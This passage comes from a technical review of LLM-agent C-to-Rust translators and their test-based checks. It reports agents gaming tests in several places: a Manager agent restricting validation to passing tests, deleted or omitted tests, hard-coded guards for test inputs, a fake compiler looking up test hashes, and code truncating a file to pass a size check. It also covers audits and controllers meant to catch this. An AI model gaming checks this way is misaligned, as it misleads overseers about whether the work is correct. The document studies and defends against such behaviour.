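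Allowing some changes to the tests is reasonable because a model translated RustPrint's tests, so a failure may come from an error in the test. But the repair agent stops as soon as the test passes, and changing an expected value is often easier than fixing a bug, so the same agent shouldn't decide whether the test or the code is wrong. The prompt reduces the pressure to change tests somewhat by letting the agent give up on a test after too many attempts.

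Le-Anh and colleagues don't report any case of RustPrint's repair agent weakening a test. They also ran RustPrint's translations on tests from a different system, Claude Code. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the translations passed an average of 99.4% of those tests and 98.0% of RustPrint's own. If the agent had weakened many of its own tests, the pass rate would more likely be higher on RustPrint's tests than on Claude Code's, although Claude Code's tests may be easier.

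RustPrint's test suite can also shrink less obviously, when a C test calls a function that has no counterpart in the Rust. The agent that translates the tests leaves that test out and is instructed not to list the omission, so features missing from the Rust go untested. The mujs Validator made a similar mistake, but RustPrint's agent is following its instructions.

Le-Anh and colleagues noticed that both RustPrint and Claude Code tended to omit tests for features that their translations lacked. For example, Claude Code's translation of libfixmath, a C library for arithmetic, passed all of its own tests but only 45% of RustPrint's. Counting every untranslated C test as a failure would expose such gaps.

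### Restoring files after each round

The Singapore ACToR limits which files each of its two agents can change. The translator may edit only the Rust source file, and the discriminator, which searches for inputs on which the C and Rust programs behave differently, may edit only the test files. Both can read the C code and the build scripts but not change them. Li and colleagues enforce these limits by having the system restore every file outside an agent's permitted list to its previous state after each round.

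The set of tests is also append-only, so it can grow but never shrink. When the translator submits its work, a separate validator compiles the Rust, checks that it contains no `unsafe` code, and runs every test. If any step fails, the translator has to try again. The validator is an ordinary function, so no agent can give it different instructions the way the Manager did in the second pocketpy attempt.

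An append-only rule would also have prevented the deletion of the 21 mujs tests. Reboot could not adopt the rule unchanged, because its Simplifier has to remove tests along with features, but it could apply the rule within each level once that level's tests are settled. To enforce the rule, the system would have to compare the tests' contents as well as count them, since an agent could rewrite an old test without changing the total.

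At the end of a round, it is safer to restore the files before running the validator, because the agent may have altered the test runner during the round. If the validator runs first, it may use the altered version and record a false pass. The next round would probably expose that pass, but a false pass in the last round would go undetected. Li and colleagues don't specify which step comes first.

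Restoring files doesn't stop the translator from special-casing the tests in the code it is allowed to write, because it can read and run every test in the set. A Rust file that called the C program would also pass the check, since it would compile, contain no `unsafe` code and give the right result on every test.

After a fixed number of retries, the loop continues with the latest version of the translation even if some tests still fail, so the final translation may not pass all of its visible tests. One advantage is that the failing tests stay in the set, where anyone can see them, and the translator can finish without faking a pass.

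Li and colleagues reviewed their final translations of 63 programs by hand and found no constructs meant to bypass the checks. This is good evidence that blatant evasion is rare in work of this kind. But the programs average 473 lines, about a fiftieth of the length of pocketpy, and the Reboot agents bypassed the check when the task was too large for them. Li and colleagues also don't say whether their review counted special-casing.

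### Separate roles in a fixed order

Reboot relies more heavily on agents to check each other's work. To keep the Manager from skipping a check, Wang and colleagues added a controller, an ordinary program that works as a *finite-state machine*, with a fixed list of permitted next steps at each point in the process. Validation must come before code review, and code review before cleanup, which is the last step. The Cleanup agent can still edit files after the code review, however. If the Manager proposes a step out of order, the controller rejects it and the Manager must propose another.

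Each agent runs in its own *container*, an isolated environment that limits which files it can reach. The controller and the software that logs the agents' actions run outside the containers, so an agent can't change the rules or edit its own log. Reboot also saves a copy of the project's tracked files after every step, which makes it possible to recover a deleted test and see when it disappeared.

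All the workers on a level share one folder, which holds both the Rust and the tests, and all of them can write to it. The Translator can therefore change a test, and only the workers' instructions forbid it. The logs and saved copies help someone investigate afterwards, but they don't stop a bad change unless a person or a program checks them in time.

In the second pocketpy attempt, the checks the controller requires took place in the required order, but the Manager asked for validation of only the passing tests. The controller checks which agent works next, but not what the Manager asks that agent to do, so it treated this validation the same as one covering all 83 tests.

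The additional agents offered little protection because they were not independent. The CodeReviewer was supposed to double-check the Validator, but the Manager had given both the same reduced task. The new Manager in the double-check run used the same model and had the same impossible assignment as the first. Agents built on one model can take the same shortcut, just as translations by one model can share a mistake.

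A stronger design would have the controller run the tests itself. It could take a clean copy of the full suite, check it against a list made before the translation began, and refuse to continue if any test is missing or failing. It could also run the Rust in a container without the C program and compare the output with results collected by running the C elsewhere. This would expose a translation that called the C program, as long as no copy of that program remained in the Rust project. Agents or people would still have to settle questions that a fixed program can't, such as whether a disputed test is wrong.

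### Scanning the code for test data

Special-casing leaves the tests untouched, so the evidence for it is in the Rust code. One way to look for it is to scan that code for *literals* (fixed numbers and strings written into a program) and compare them with the tests' inputs and expected outputs. In the `strtol` example, a scan would flag the guard `if s == " 12" { return 12; }` because it contains both the input and the expected output of a test.

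A scan would also flag correct code. The numeric-prefix version of `read_number` contains the number 13 because C's white-space characters include codes 9 to 13, and one of the tests in that example happens to expect the output 13. Numbers such as 0 and 1 will match in almost any program. A scan would also flag a correctly translated interpreter, because its error messages must be the same as the C version's, and the tests will contain them too.

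Ignoring any literal that also appears in the C source removes many of these false alarms, including most error messages. It doesn't help with the 13, because the white-space rule is inside the C library and the number appears nowhere in the C function. Scans can also miss real cases. The fake C compiler in SpecBench looked up each test program's hash in a table of expected outputs, so searching for the programs' text would have found nothing. Searching for the expected outputs might have worked.

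Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, built an auditing system that requires further proof before it rejects a program. TestJack examines solutions that have already passed the tests of general coding benchmarks, which are not about translation. An audit agent looks for several warning signs:

- expected outputs written into the code
- special treatment of tested inputs
- code that detects a test environment
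- changes to the software that runs the tests
- unfinished functions behind a part that works in the tests

For each suspected problem, TestJack requires an agent to write a new test that the benchmark's reference solution passes and the suspect solution fails. A second agent then discards any test that checks for something the task didn't require. TestJack rejects a solution only if the solution fails one of the remaining tests, and anyone can rerun that test to confirm the result.

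The same procedure would suit C-to-Rust translation, because the original C can supply the right answer for any input. To confirm that the guard is a special case, the auditor could change `" 12"` to `" 14"`. The C returns 14, while the version with the guard returns 0. For inputs similar to `" 13"`, the numeric-prefix version would match the C, so the auditor could drop that alarm, although a few matching results don't prove that the rest of the function is right. Reviewing the new tests would also be simpler than in TestJack, because a difference counts against the Rust unless the input triggers undefined behavior in the C.

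TestJack rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of the 4,487 passing solutions that Yao and colleagues examined. The rejected solutions include some that overlooked a requirement and some that gamed the tests, so 34.4% is not an estimate of how often agents special-case.

In one reported example, the benchmark's test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. The agent's code cut off the end of the file to make it small enough, under the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The code contained no values from the test, so any search for test data would miss it. The shortened file was no longer valid, and trying to decompress it would have exposed the damage.

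## Pass rates on tests the translator never saw

Held-out tests can detect overfitting even when nothing in the code looks suspicious, whereas an audit like TestJack's starts from suspicious code. Wang and colleagues wrote a held-out suite for each of the six interpreters that Reboot translated.

### Six interpreters, two sets of tests

| Program | Lines of C | Provided tests (all passed) | Lines of C they run | Provided tests per 1,000 lines | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
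|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 | 88% | 102 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) | 8.2 |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 | 74% | 44 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) | 21.2 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 | 85% | 18 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) | 21.4 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 | 88% | 11 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) | 25.2 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 | 81% | 18 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) | 30.5 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 | 81% | 4 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) | 38.4 |

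The perfect scores on the provided tests are weak evidence that the translations are correct, because the translator had to pass them all to finish. On the held-out tests, the six translations together failed 276 of 1,096.

Some of the projects came with good test suites. For the others, Wang and colleagues added tests until each suite ran at least 70% of the lines of C. They wrote the held-out tests separately. One researcher spent 10 to 20 hours on each program, studying its features and writing about ten test programs by hand. A coding agent then helped add more, and the researcher checked every expected output by running the test on the original C.

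The researchers wrote these suites before looking at any translation and ran them only after the whole translation was finished. Someone who had read the Rust might have aimed the tests at its weak spots or avoided them, and running the tests earlier could have given the agents hints. Information about the tests could still have leaked, because one of the researchers also answered the questions that Reboot passed to its human user. The logged answers are mostly general, such as an instruction to fix every failing test.

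Line coverage doesn't explain why the gaps vary so much. The provided tests run 88% of the C in both wren and mujs, but the gap is 8 points for wren and 25 for mujs. The number of provided tests per line of code fits better, since programs with more tests per line did better on the held-out tests, with only picoc out of order. SpecBench's larger programs also had fewer tests per line and larger gaps. But six programs are too few to settle the matter, and each provided test is a whole file that may contain several checks.

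Each row of the table comes from one run. Coding agents rarely do the same thing twice, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat the runs because each cost between $460 and $1,780. For a security study, they also translated a second version of mujs, after putting 20 of its old vulnerabilities back into the code. That translation passed 78.0% of the same held-out tests, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary version. This difference of about three points is small compared with the 30 points between wren and pocketpy, but one pair of runs is weak evidence of how much the results vary.

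The results also include only pass rates, not the causes of the 276 failures. Some failures may come from features that the Rust code handles wrongly or not at all, and others from code written to pass particular provided tests. Reboot's Validator was told to look for hard-coded return values, which should have removed the crudest code of this second kind.

### Equal visible scores, unequal translations

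Wang and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They removed feature reduction, their name for splitting the translation into levels, so the agents translated each program all at once. The model and the provided tests stayed the same, and the prompts barely changed.

| Program | Provided tests passed without feature reduction | Held-out pass rate with it | Held-out pass rate without it |
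|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 851 of 851 | 91.8% | 85.6% |
| awk | 279 of 279 | 78.8% | 71.9% |
| gnu-bc | 133 of 134 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| mujs | 187 of 187 | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| picoc | 152 of 154 | 69.5% | 49.0% |

For wren, awk and mujs, both translations passed every provided test, so a developer could not have used those results to choose between them. On the held-out tests, the two translations' pass rates differed by 6 to 9 points for these programs and by 20 points for picoc.

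Extra working time can't explain all of this. Without feature reduction, the mujs and wren runs took longer and still did worse, although the picoc run took less than half as long. Wang and colleagues think smaller steps let the agents handle details more carefully. Two translations built against the same visible tests can have very different gaps, so the gap depends on how the translator works as well as on the tests it sees.

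For mujs, there was a second held-out suite, Test262, the official conformance suite for JavaScript. It has about 11,725 tests for the edition that mujs implements. Wang and colleagues scored the Rust only on the 9,853 tests that the original C passes. This is the right choice for measuring equivalence, because a faithful translation should fail wherever the C fails.

| Translation | Provided tests | Researchers' held-out tests | Test262 subset |
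|---|---|---|---|
| mujs, with feature reduction | 100% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| mujs, without | 100% | 65.6% | 35.9% |
| mujs with old vulnerabilities, with feature reduction | 100% | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| mujs with old vulnerabilities, without | 100% | 66.1% | 28.8% |

Without feature reduction, the gap for ordinary mujs is 34 points on the researchers' tests and 64 on Test262. Feature reduction helps by 9 points on one suite and 48 on the other. The pattern is the same for the version with the old vulnerabilities.

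Wang and colleagues suggest that their own tests, written in a relatively short time, are mostly easier than a full conformance suite. That explains the low Test262 scores without feature reduction, but not why the ordinary mujs translation with feature reduction scored nine points higher on Test262 than on the supposedly easier tests.

Another likely factor is that tests fail in groups. If thousands of conformance tests rely on one operation, a single mistake in it fails them all, while a small handwritten suite might use that operation only a few times. In an extreme case, two of the four translations could not pass any Test262 test until the researchers made minor fixes to the test harness. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026), a study of failures in code-translation benchmarks, calls a failure "evaluation-induced" if correcting only the evaluation setup makes the program pass. Without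 the harness fixes, the mujs translation made without feature reduction would have scored 0% instead of 35.9%, and 3,538 of its failures would have been evaluation-induced by that definition.

The gap can also be small for a bad reason. The two failed attempts to translate pocketpy without feature reduction, one of which ended in a rigged validation, make this clear:

| Translation of pocketpy | Provided tests | Held-out tests | Gap in points |
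|---|---|---|---|
| First failed attempt | 13.3% | 14.8% | −1.5 |
| Second failed attempt | 60.2% | 48.8% | 11.5 |
| Completed, with feature reduction | 100% | 61.6% | 38.4 |

The abandoned first attempt is plainly the worst of the three, but it has the best gap because it fails nearly every test, which makes the gap negative. A gap therefore means little unless the held-out pass rate is reported with it.

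### Feedback that raises the held-out score

Test feedback can also make a translation more faithful on inputs the translator never saw. The best evidence comes from Schesch and Ernst, who ran the Washington ACTOR on the TRACTOR benchmark with and without its validation step.

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives a translator the C source and the files needed to build it, but none of the test inputs or expected outputs. The scores below are therefore held-out scores, even though the agent ran many tests of its own.

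| Part of the benchmark | Cases | Passed without validation | Passed with validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 01, small and simple programs | 123 | 121 | 123 |
| Battery 02, harder features such as heap memory | 86 | 72 | 73 |
| Perlin noise library | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPHINCS+ | 128 | 36 | 128 |
| Total | 338 | 230 | 325 |

All the SPHINCS+ cases come from one C program, so correcting one shared mistake could turn dozens of failures into passes. On the other 210 cases, validation raised the number of passes only from 194 to 197.

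SPHINCS+ is unusually well suited to this kind of feedback. It produces digital signatures through long chains of hashing, so one wrong bit early on changes everything after it. Schesch and Ernst point out that even simple tests fail unless the Rust implements the same algorithm as the C. The wrong hexagonal-number function could pass at n = 0 and n = 1 by coincidence, but a wrong hash function has almost no chance of giving the right output for even one input. An agent could still write a special case for a tested input, but it has little reason to if it can choose new inputs at any time.

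Validation helped much less where errors affect only unusual inputs. On the synthetic half of Battery 02, it increased the Rust from about 8,000 lines to 12,000 and the unsafe share from 24% to 31%, but did not raise the number of passes. Schesch and Ernst traced nine of the Washington ACTOR's failures across the benchmark to input handling. In three of them, the C stops reading at the first zero byte and the Rust keeps reading. In two others, the C accepts text that only begins with a number and the Rust rejects it, much like the first translation of `read_number`. An agent will find such differences only if it tries those inputs.

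The software around the model also affected the pass rate. The main results used an agent tool called Kiro. With Claude Code, the same method passed 116 of the 128 SPHINCS+ cases, and in the other 12 the Rust copied only part of some data, such as 16 bytes out of 32. With OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4, it passed 44, because only one of the program's hash functions was translated correctly. Both the Claude Code and Codex runs included validation.

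The ablation also doesn't show which part of the validation step helped. That step accounts for about 58% of the system's cost, so it gives the agent more time and a second look at the code as well as test results. A second look without any tests might have produced some of the improvement on SPHINCS+.

### When the test contradicts the C

The Washington ACTOR's results on a different benchmark look at first like a large generalization gap. *CRUST-Bench* (2025) has 100 C projects, each with a Rust interface for the translator to fill in and a set of Rust tests. Schesch and Ernst used 87 of them. The agent's translations passed the tests of 56 projects when it had only the C code and the interface, and the tests of 82 when it could also read the tests and repair its code against them.

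The 56 is a held-out score, while the 82 is a visible score because the agent had used the same tests to repair the translations being scored. The extra 26 projects might therefore contain real repairs, code fitted to the tests, or both. Schesch and Ernst inspected all 26, comparing each failing test with the original C.

In five projects, they found genuine translation bugs that the tests had helped the agent fix. In the other 21, they concluded that nobody could have worked out the test's expected value from the C code. The agent had translated the C correctly, but its translation failed the test.

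One of the 21 is Simple_Config, a library for configuration files. The C code prints a newline after each entry. The project's own C test compares only the beginning of the output with the expected text, so it doesn't check the newline. The person who adapted the test for CRUST-Bench required the whole output to equal a fixed string, which has no newline at the end.

Suppose the entry is `port=80`. There are two outputs that a Rust translation might plausibly give:

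| Rust output | Original C test | CRUST-Bench test | Same as the C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `port=80` followed by a newline | pass | fail | yes |
| `port=80` alone | pass | pass | no |

A translation can pass the CRUST-Bench test only by dropping the newline that the C code prints. An agent that can't see the test has no reason to do this, so its faithful translation fails. Seeing the test leads an agent to remove the newline, which raises its score but makes the translation worse. If another program prints several entries in a row and relies on the newlines to separate them, the entries now run together.

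An agent that leaves out the newline everywhere is following a general rule, not special-casing an input or tampering with the check. The fault lies in the oracle, because the test requires the missing newline. Reading the Rust for suspicious constants wouldn't reveal the problem, but running the C on the same input would show the difference at once.

Schesch and Ernst's second example is about precision. In Math_Library_in_C, the C code adds numbers in an 80-bit format, which keeps rounding errors within the test's tolerance. The Rust interface supplied by the benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, and a direct translation at that precision isn't accurate enough to pass. The project still passed once the agent had the tests, so the agent must have found another way to reach the expected value. Schesch and Ernst don't describe it. The agent could have used a more accurate method of adding or copied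 the value from the test, and the pass rate would be the same in either case.

If the 21 translations are as faithful as Schesch and Ernst believe, the Washington ACTOR translated 77 of the 87 projects correctly without the tests, not 56, and up to 21 of its 82 passes with the tests may belong to programs that no longer match the C. Their judgment calls for some caution because they were assessing their own system and compiled and ran the C in only "several cases". But they had already excluded the other 13 projects in CRUST-Bench because of faulty tests, and the benchmark's developers acknowledged those errors and fixed them. By their count, a faithful translation would have failed the tests of 34 of the 100 projects in the version they used.

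In their discussion of limitations, Schesch and Ernst give a second explanation, that the difference between 56 and 82 measures how weak the agent's own tests are. Their inspection doesn't support this. Better tests by the agent might have caught the five real bugs, but in the other 21 projects, more testing against the C code would only have confirmed the output that CRUST-Bench rejects.

Their experiments with shorter prompts suggest that once the agent could see the tests, its score barely depended on how good its instructions were. When they removed nearly all of the guidance from Claude Code's translation prompt, the number of projects passed fell from 56 to 41 without access to the CRUST-Bench tests, but stayed at 75 with access. Removing only the instruction to compile, read the errors and try again lowered the score from 56 to 31 without the tests, but only from 75 to 73 with them.

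Recorded answers also differ from the C program's output outside CRUST-Bench. Hassnain re-tested AdaTrans, a translator whose repair loop compares the Rust program's output with recorded answers for each programming problem. For 7 of the 100 problems whose translations compiled, the C program does not reproduce those answers. Nine of the 100 translations contain a defect, and in three of those nine the Rust matches the recorded answer instead of the C.

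A wrong expected output in a test can make the generalization gap look too large or too small. If the error is in the held-out suite, a faithful translation fails that test and looks overfitted. If it is in the visible suite, the translator can pass the test only by departing from the C program's behavior. When both suites contain the same error, the unfaithful translation passes both and the gap is zero.

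The live C program is a stronger oracle than recorded answers, because it can't contain a copying error made by someone adapting a test. Recorded answers are still useful, for example when the Rust has to run in a container without the C, but they should come from running the C, not from someone's idea of what it does. TRACTOR's developers handle this well. Okhravi and colleagues explain that an automatic process reruns the recorded tests on the C whenever someone proposes a change to the collection.

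Even a live oracle needs a strict comparison. A differential test that ran the C version of Simple_Config but compared only the first seven characters of the output, as the original C test in effect does, would accept `port=80` with or without the newline. Undefined behavior also causes problems. TRACTOR treats the compiled C's output as correct even where the C standard leaves the behavior undefined, although automatic scoring skips tests that its developers have marked as relying on undefined behavior. Some unmarked tests evidently remain, because Schesch and Ernst attribute three of the Washington ACTOR's failures to undefined behavior in the C. Those three are not translation errors under the stricter definition of equivalence.

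### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues checked the expected outputs of their held-out tests against the C code, so faulty tests can't explain Reboot's gaps. The two main remaining explanations are that repair fitted the Rust to the provided tests, or that the Rust is incomplete, with mistakes in places those tests don't reach.

A translation can be severely incomplete even when it appears to succeed. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on C projects without the guidance their own system provides. The agent reported that the Rust compiled and passed its tests, but it had translated only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases. A held-out suite would show a large gap between visible and held-out pass rates for such a translation, even if the agent had not overfitted to the visible tests.

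To distinguish overfitting from incomplete translation, researchers would have to run one translator on the same C programs twice, once with test results during repair and once without, and compare both versions with the running C program on inputs withheld from the translator. They would also have to check which inputs cause failures. Overfitted code should pass the visible tests and fail on close variants of them, as the guard for `" 12"` fails on `" 13"`. An incomplete translation should fail mostly on features that the visible tests leave out, with or without feedback.

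No published study appears to have done this for C-to-Rust translation. Reboot's ablation changed how the agents divided the work but kept the visible tests the same. The Washington ACTOR's validation ablation removed both the agent's tests and more than half of its working budget, and its CRUST-Bench comparison scored one side on visible tests.

The closest experiments come from other kinds of programming. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests while keeping the held-out set fixed and got mixed results, but their agents had no C program to consult. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares agents that extend code written by other agents with agents that extend code written by people. For GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, leaving the tests from earlier requests in the project raised scores by 4 to 5 points on both kinds of code. The tests guarded against breaking old features.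 They also revealed names and conventions that the next task assumed, much as the tests in CRUST-Bench supplied information missing from the source.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) came closest to isolating the effect of feedback. The study tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on short Python tasks. İşcan selected 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the public tests, and gave each pair four more attempts under several conditions. An attempt succeeded only if it passed both the public tests and a hidden set.

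| What the model saw before each new attempt | Successes out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 26 |
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed code and facts from the failed tests | 26 |

Information about failed tests helped a model that was also shown its own faulty code, but only enough to match a model that started afresh. Eniser and colleagues found something similar with FLOURINE, where restarting a translation worked better than repairing it. Results from models this small may not generalize well to current agents. Counting only the solutions that passed both sets of tests also leaves out those that passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones, which would reveal overfitting. A C-to-Rust version of the experiment would need to give both groups the same number of attempts, because if only the group with feedback could try again,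 any gain from the extra attempts would look like a gain from the feedback.

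## A re-test of eleven published translators

Hassnain, at the University of California, Davis, ran the released output of eleven C-to-Rust translators against the original C. The output of all eleven included faulty translations, 126 in total, and the systems' own checks had accepted 86 of them. Researchers have yet to measure how much test feedback distorts such translations.

### What 34 systems report about their checks

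Hassnain first surveyed 69 candidate systems, of which 34 qualified. A system qualified if it used a language model to write or repair the Rust, was public by the end of October 2026, and reported a success rate from an automatic correctness check.

In 25 of the 34 systems, the repair loop runs test inputs. Only six of those 25 report results on inputs the loop never used, two of them for only part of their evaluation. The six include Reboot, ORBIT, AdaTrans, the Singapore ACToR and the Washington ACTOR. In another eight systems, the loop runs no inputs, so every evaluation input is new to it. The last system, Heimdall, uses a symbolic check that runs no inputs. It is also the only one of the 34 whose developers tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong.

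Hassnain could run both the original C and the translated Rust released for eleven systems. Reboot and the Singapore ACToR are not among them. Heimdall isn't either, because its programs run inside the Linux kernel. Of the eleven, only AdaTrans and the Washington ACTOR report results on held-out inputs.

### Running the C and the Rust side by side

For each system, Hassnain built the C and the released Rust and wrote a harness that gives both the same input. The Rust builds follow the settings of the system's own pipeline. These settings can change the result, because Rust's debug builds normally stop a program on integer overflow, while its release builds let the value wrap around. Hassnain reran 30 crashes and 58 wrong integer results under the other setting, and 86 of the 88 still differed from the C.

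Fixed scripts generate all but three of the inputs, and no language model is involved. For a function that takes integers, the scripts try the ends of the range, powers of two and their neighbors, and some values in between. For a command-line program, they try each option alone and in pairs, on files that are empty, large, binary or missing. For a library, they make fixed sequences of calls. These inputs often cover far more than the original check. For example, Hassnain ran 8,574 cases on the four programs tested from C2SaferRust, whose own check had run 47.

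The harness compares return values, printed output, error messages, exit codes and any files the programs write. When a system's own check also compares one of these outputs, the harness is no stricter than that check. Differences that appear only in error messages don't count as defects.

A single mistake can produce hundreds of differing outputs, so Hassnain counts causes rather than outputs. The last step for each difference is to find the faulty code in the Rust source. Differences with the same cause count as one *defect*, and a translation can contain several defects.

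### Which differences count

A difference counts against the translation only if the C program is well-defined on that input. The hexagonal-number function is well-defined at n = 3, so the Rust version's wrong answer there is a defect. From n = 32,769 upward, the C result overflows a signed 32-bit integer, so a difference there would not count against the Rust version.

Nobody can check this by hand for thousands of inputs, so Hassnain runs the C program on each differing input in several ways:

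- **With sanitizers.** These are compiler features that make a program report certain kinds of undefined behavior as it runs. The C has to run without a report when built with each of two compilers, GCC and Clang.
- **At three optimization levels.** The sanitizers don't detect every read of memory that the program never set. Such a read often gives a different result when the compiler optimizes the code differently, so the C has to give the same result at all three levels.
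- **With signed and unsigned characters.** C lets each platform decide whether a plain `char` can be negative. If the result depends on that choice, the difference doesn't count.

If any of these runs fails or times out, Hassnain discards the input. This rule can miss undefined behavior. One C program read leftover data from the stack, and neither the sanitizers nor the optimization levels revealed it, so Hassnain excluded that case by hand.

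The rule can also discard real problems. C2SaferRust's version of `uniq`, a utility that removes repeated lines, crashes on some inputs. The crash doesn't count because the original C adds zero to a null pointer whenever it reads input, which is undefined behavior under the C17 standard. Most users would still call the crash a bug.

Hassnain also excluded inputs that break a condition stated in the C program's name, comments or documentation. Hassnain added three narrower exclusions after seeing the cases they would remove. This can bias a study, but these exclusions removed only three of 180 candidate defects. The first two exclusions removed twelve. Hassnain also removed four candidates that were hangs or build failures and one whose cause could not be confirmed, which left 160.

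### The counts

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defects | Defective ones its own check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Washington ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 57 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 17 | 1 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
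| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 40 defective translations that no check accepted had either failed their system's check or come without a recorded verdict.

Hassnain classifies 93 of the 160 defects as outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs for which the C is still well-defined. In 12 more, the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded answer instead of the C. The last one concerns shifting a negative number. Of the 86 accepted translations, 56 contain an outright error, so the checks missed more than rare corner cases.

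For 81 of those 86 defective translations, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. VERT accounts for 48 of the 81, because its released check never made a useful comparison for any of its defective translations. Without VERT, the figure is 33 of 38, so the pattern doesn't depend on one system. In three of the other five cases, the check ran an input that exposes the defect but compared only part of the output.

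The table is a poor guide to which translator is best. FLOURINE's translations are single functions, most of them very short, while many of the Washington ACTOR's are whole programs that read text and so have more ways to fail. The harnesses also differ in how well they find bugs. They caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs that Hassnain planted to test them, so the true number is probably higher than the table shows.

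### A lost option in `tail`

C2SaferRust starts from C2Rust's `unsafe` translation and has a language model rewrite it piece by piece into safer Rust. It keeps a rewrite only if the test scripts that passed before still pass. Hassnain tested C2SaferRust's versions of four Unix utilities and found nine defects in three of them. C2Rust's versions behaved the same as the original C in the same tests, so the model's rewriting introduced the defects.

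One of them is in `tail`, which prints the end of a file. The command `tail -n 3` prints the last three lines, and `tail -c 3` prints the last three bytes. The C program records the choice in a global variable, which the rest of the program reads later. The rewritten Rust records it in a local variable instead. In simplified form, the mistake looks like this:

```rust
static mut COUNT_LINES: bool = true;

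fn read_option(option: &str) {
    let mut count_lines = true;
    if option == "-c" { count_lines = false; }
}
```

The local variable disappears when the function returns, and the global one is still set to count lines. If a file contains the words "one", "two", "three" and "four" on separate lines, `tail -c 3` should print "ur" and a newline, but the Rust version prints the last three lines.

C2SaferRust's log records this rewrite as a pass. But when Hassnain reran the 27 tests that the system's loop selects across its seven utilities, the released code failed two, one because of this defect. A visible test therefore exposes the error, and held-out tests were not needed to find it. Either something went wrong when the system ran that test, or the released code is not the code that passed.

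A second utility, `head`, prints the beginning of a file. When the rewritten version reads from a pipe, it drops the last part of the data if that part doesn't fill its buffer. One of C2SaferRust's acceptance tests uses a file on which `head` loses 4,095 bytes this way. However, the test is meant to check whether `head` reports a full disk, so it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a special Linux file that rejects everything written to it. The test compares only the error message and exit status, so it doesn't detect the missing data.

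### An ignored argument in His2Trans

His2Trans guides its translations with examples from earlier C-to-Rust migrations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that its versions of eight small open-source projects, about 2,900 lines of C in total, pass all 52 of their tests.

One of the projects, `buffer`, is a library for building strings. Its function `buffer_append_n` takes a string and a length, and appends only that many characters. Appending "hello" with a length of 1 should add "h", but the Rust version adds the whole word because it ignores the length it was given and measures the string instead. The unused parameter is named `_len`, and the underscore suppresses the compiler's warning about it.

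A test can expose the mistake only by passing a length other than the full length of the string, and His2Trans's tests never call this function. Hassnain found that His2Trans had checked `buffer` with 14 tests of its own instead of the project's. The project has a test for `buffer_append_n`, and the released Rust fails it.

Another of the five defects in `buffer` is a change that fixes a bug in the C program. Hassnain counts it as a defect because the C program is the oracle. A developer might prefer to keep the change but would need to know about it, and a 100% pass rate doesn't show that the two versions differ.

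The His2Trans paper warns that its pass rate covers only the behavior its tests exercise. It gives an example from `ht`, a small hash-table program. The C version stops hashing a string at the first zero byte, while a translation by Claude Code also hashes the bytes after it. Both versions pass because no test calls the hashing function directly. Wang and colleagues use this to show that His2Trans, which stops at the zero byte, is more faithful than its test score alone suggests. The same weakness in the tests hid five errors in His2Trans's own translation of `buffer`. His2Trans, C2Rust and Claude Code all passed every test on the eight projects, so the scores could not distinguish them.

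### Syzygy on empty input

Syzygy released a translation of Zopfli, a compression program with about 3,000 lines of C. Shetty and colleagues tested it on one million random strings, covering more than 95% of the C program's lines and 83% of its branches. This is a very thorough test by the standards of the field, but the translation is still wrong on the simplest possible input.

The C program writes its compressed data in blocks, inside a `do`-`while` loop. Such a loop runs its body once before it checks whether to continue, so even an empty file produces one final block. Hassnain found that the Rust version writes nothing for an empty file. Rust has no `do`-`while` loop, and an ordinary `while` loop is an easy but wrong replacement:

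```c
do { write_block(); } while (input_left());
```

```rust
while input_left() { write_block(); }
```

These two simplified loops write the same number of blocks unless the input is empty. In that case, the second loop never runs its body, because it checks its condition first.

The million random strings were between 10 and 10 million characters long. If they were drawn independently, a million passes would show with 95% confidence that the translation fails on at most about three in a million such inputs. That limit doesn't cover an empty file, which the generator could not produce however many strings it made. A single test with an empty file would have revealed the problem. Line coverage doesn't reveal it, since any non-empty input runs every line of both loops.

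### Number parsing in the Washington ACTOR

Hassnain tested 149 translations from the Washington ACTOR and found a defect in 36, including 26 that the system had counted as correct. Of the re-tested translators, this is the one whose wrong passes are hardest to blame on a weak or careless check, because its scores come from held-out tests.

About half of the 57 defects involve reading numbers from text. As in the first version of `read_number`, Rust's `parse` rejects strings such as `" 12"` and `"3.14"` that the C code accepts. Of the 26 translations that passed, 14 differ from the C code only in ways like this.

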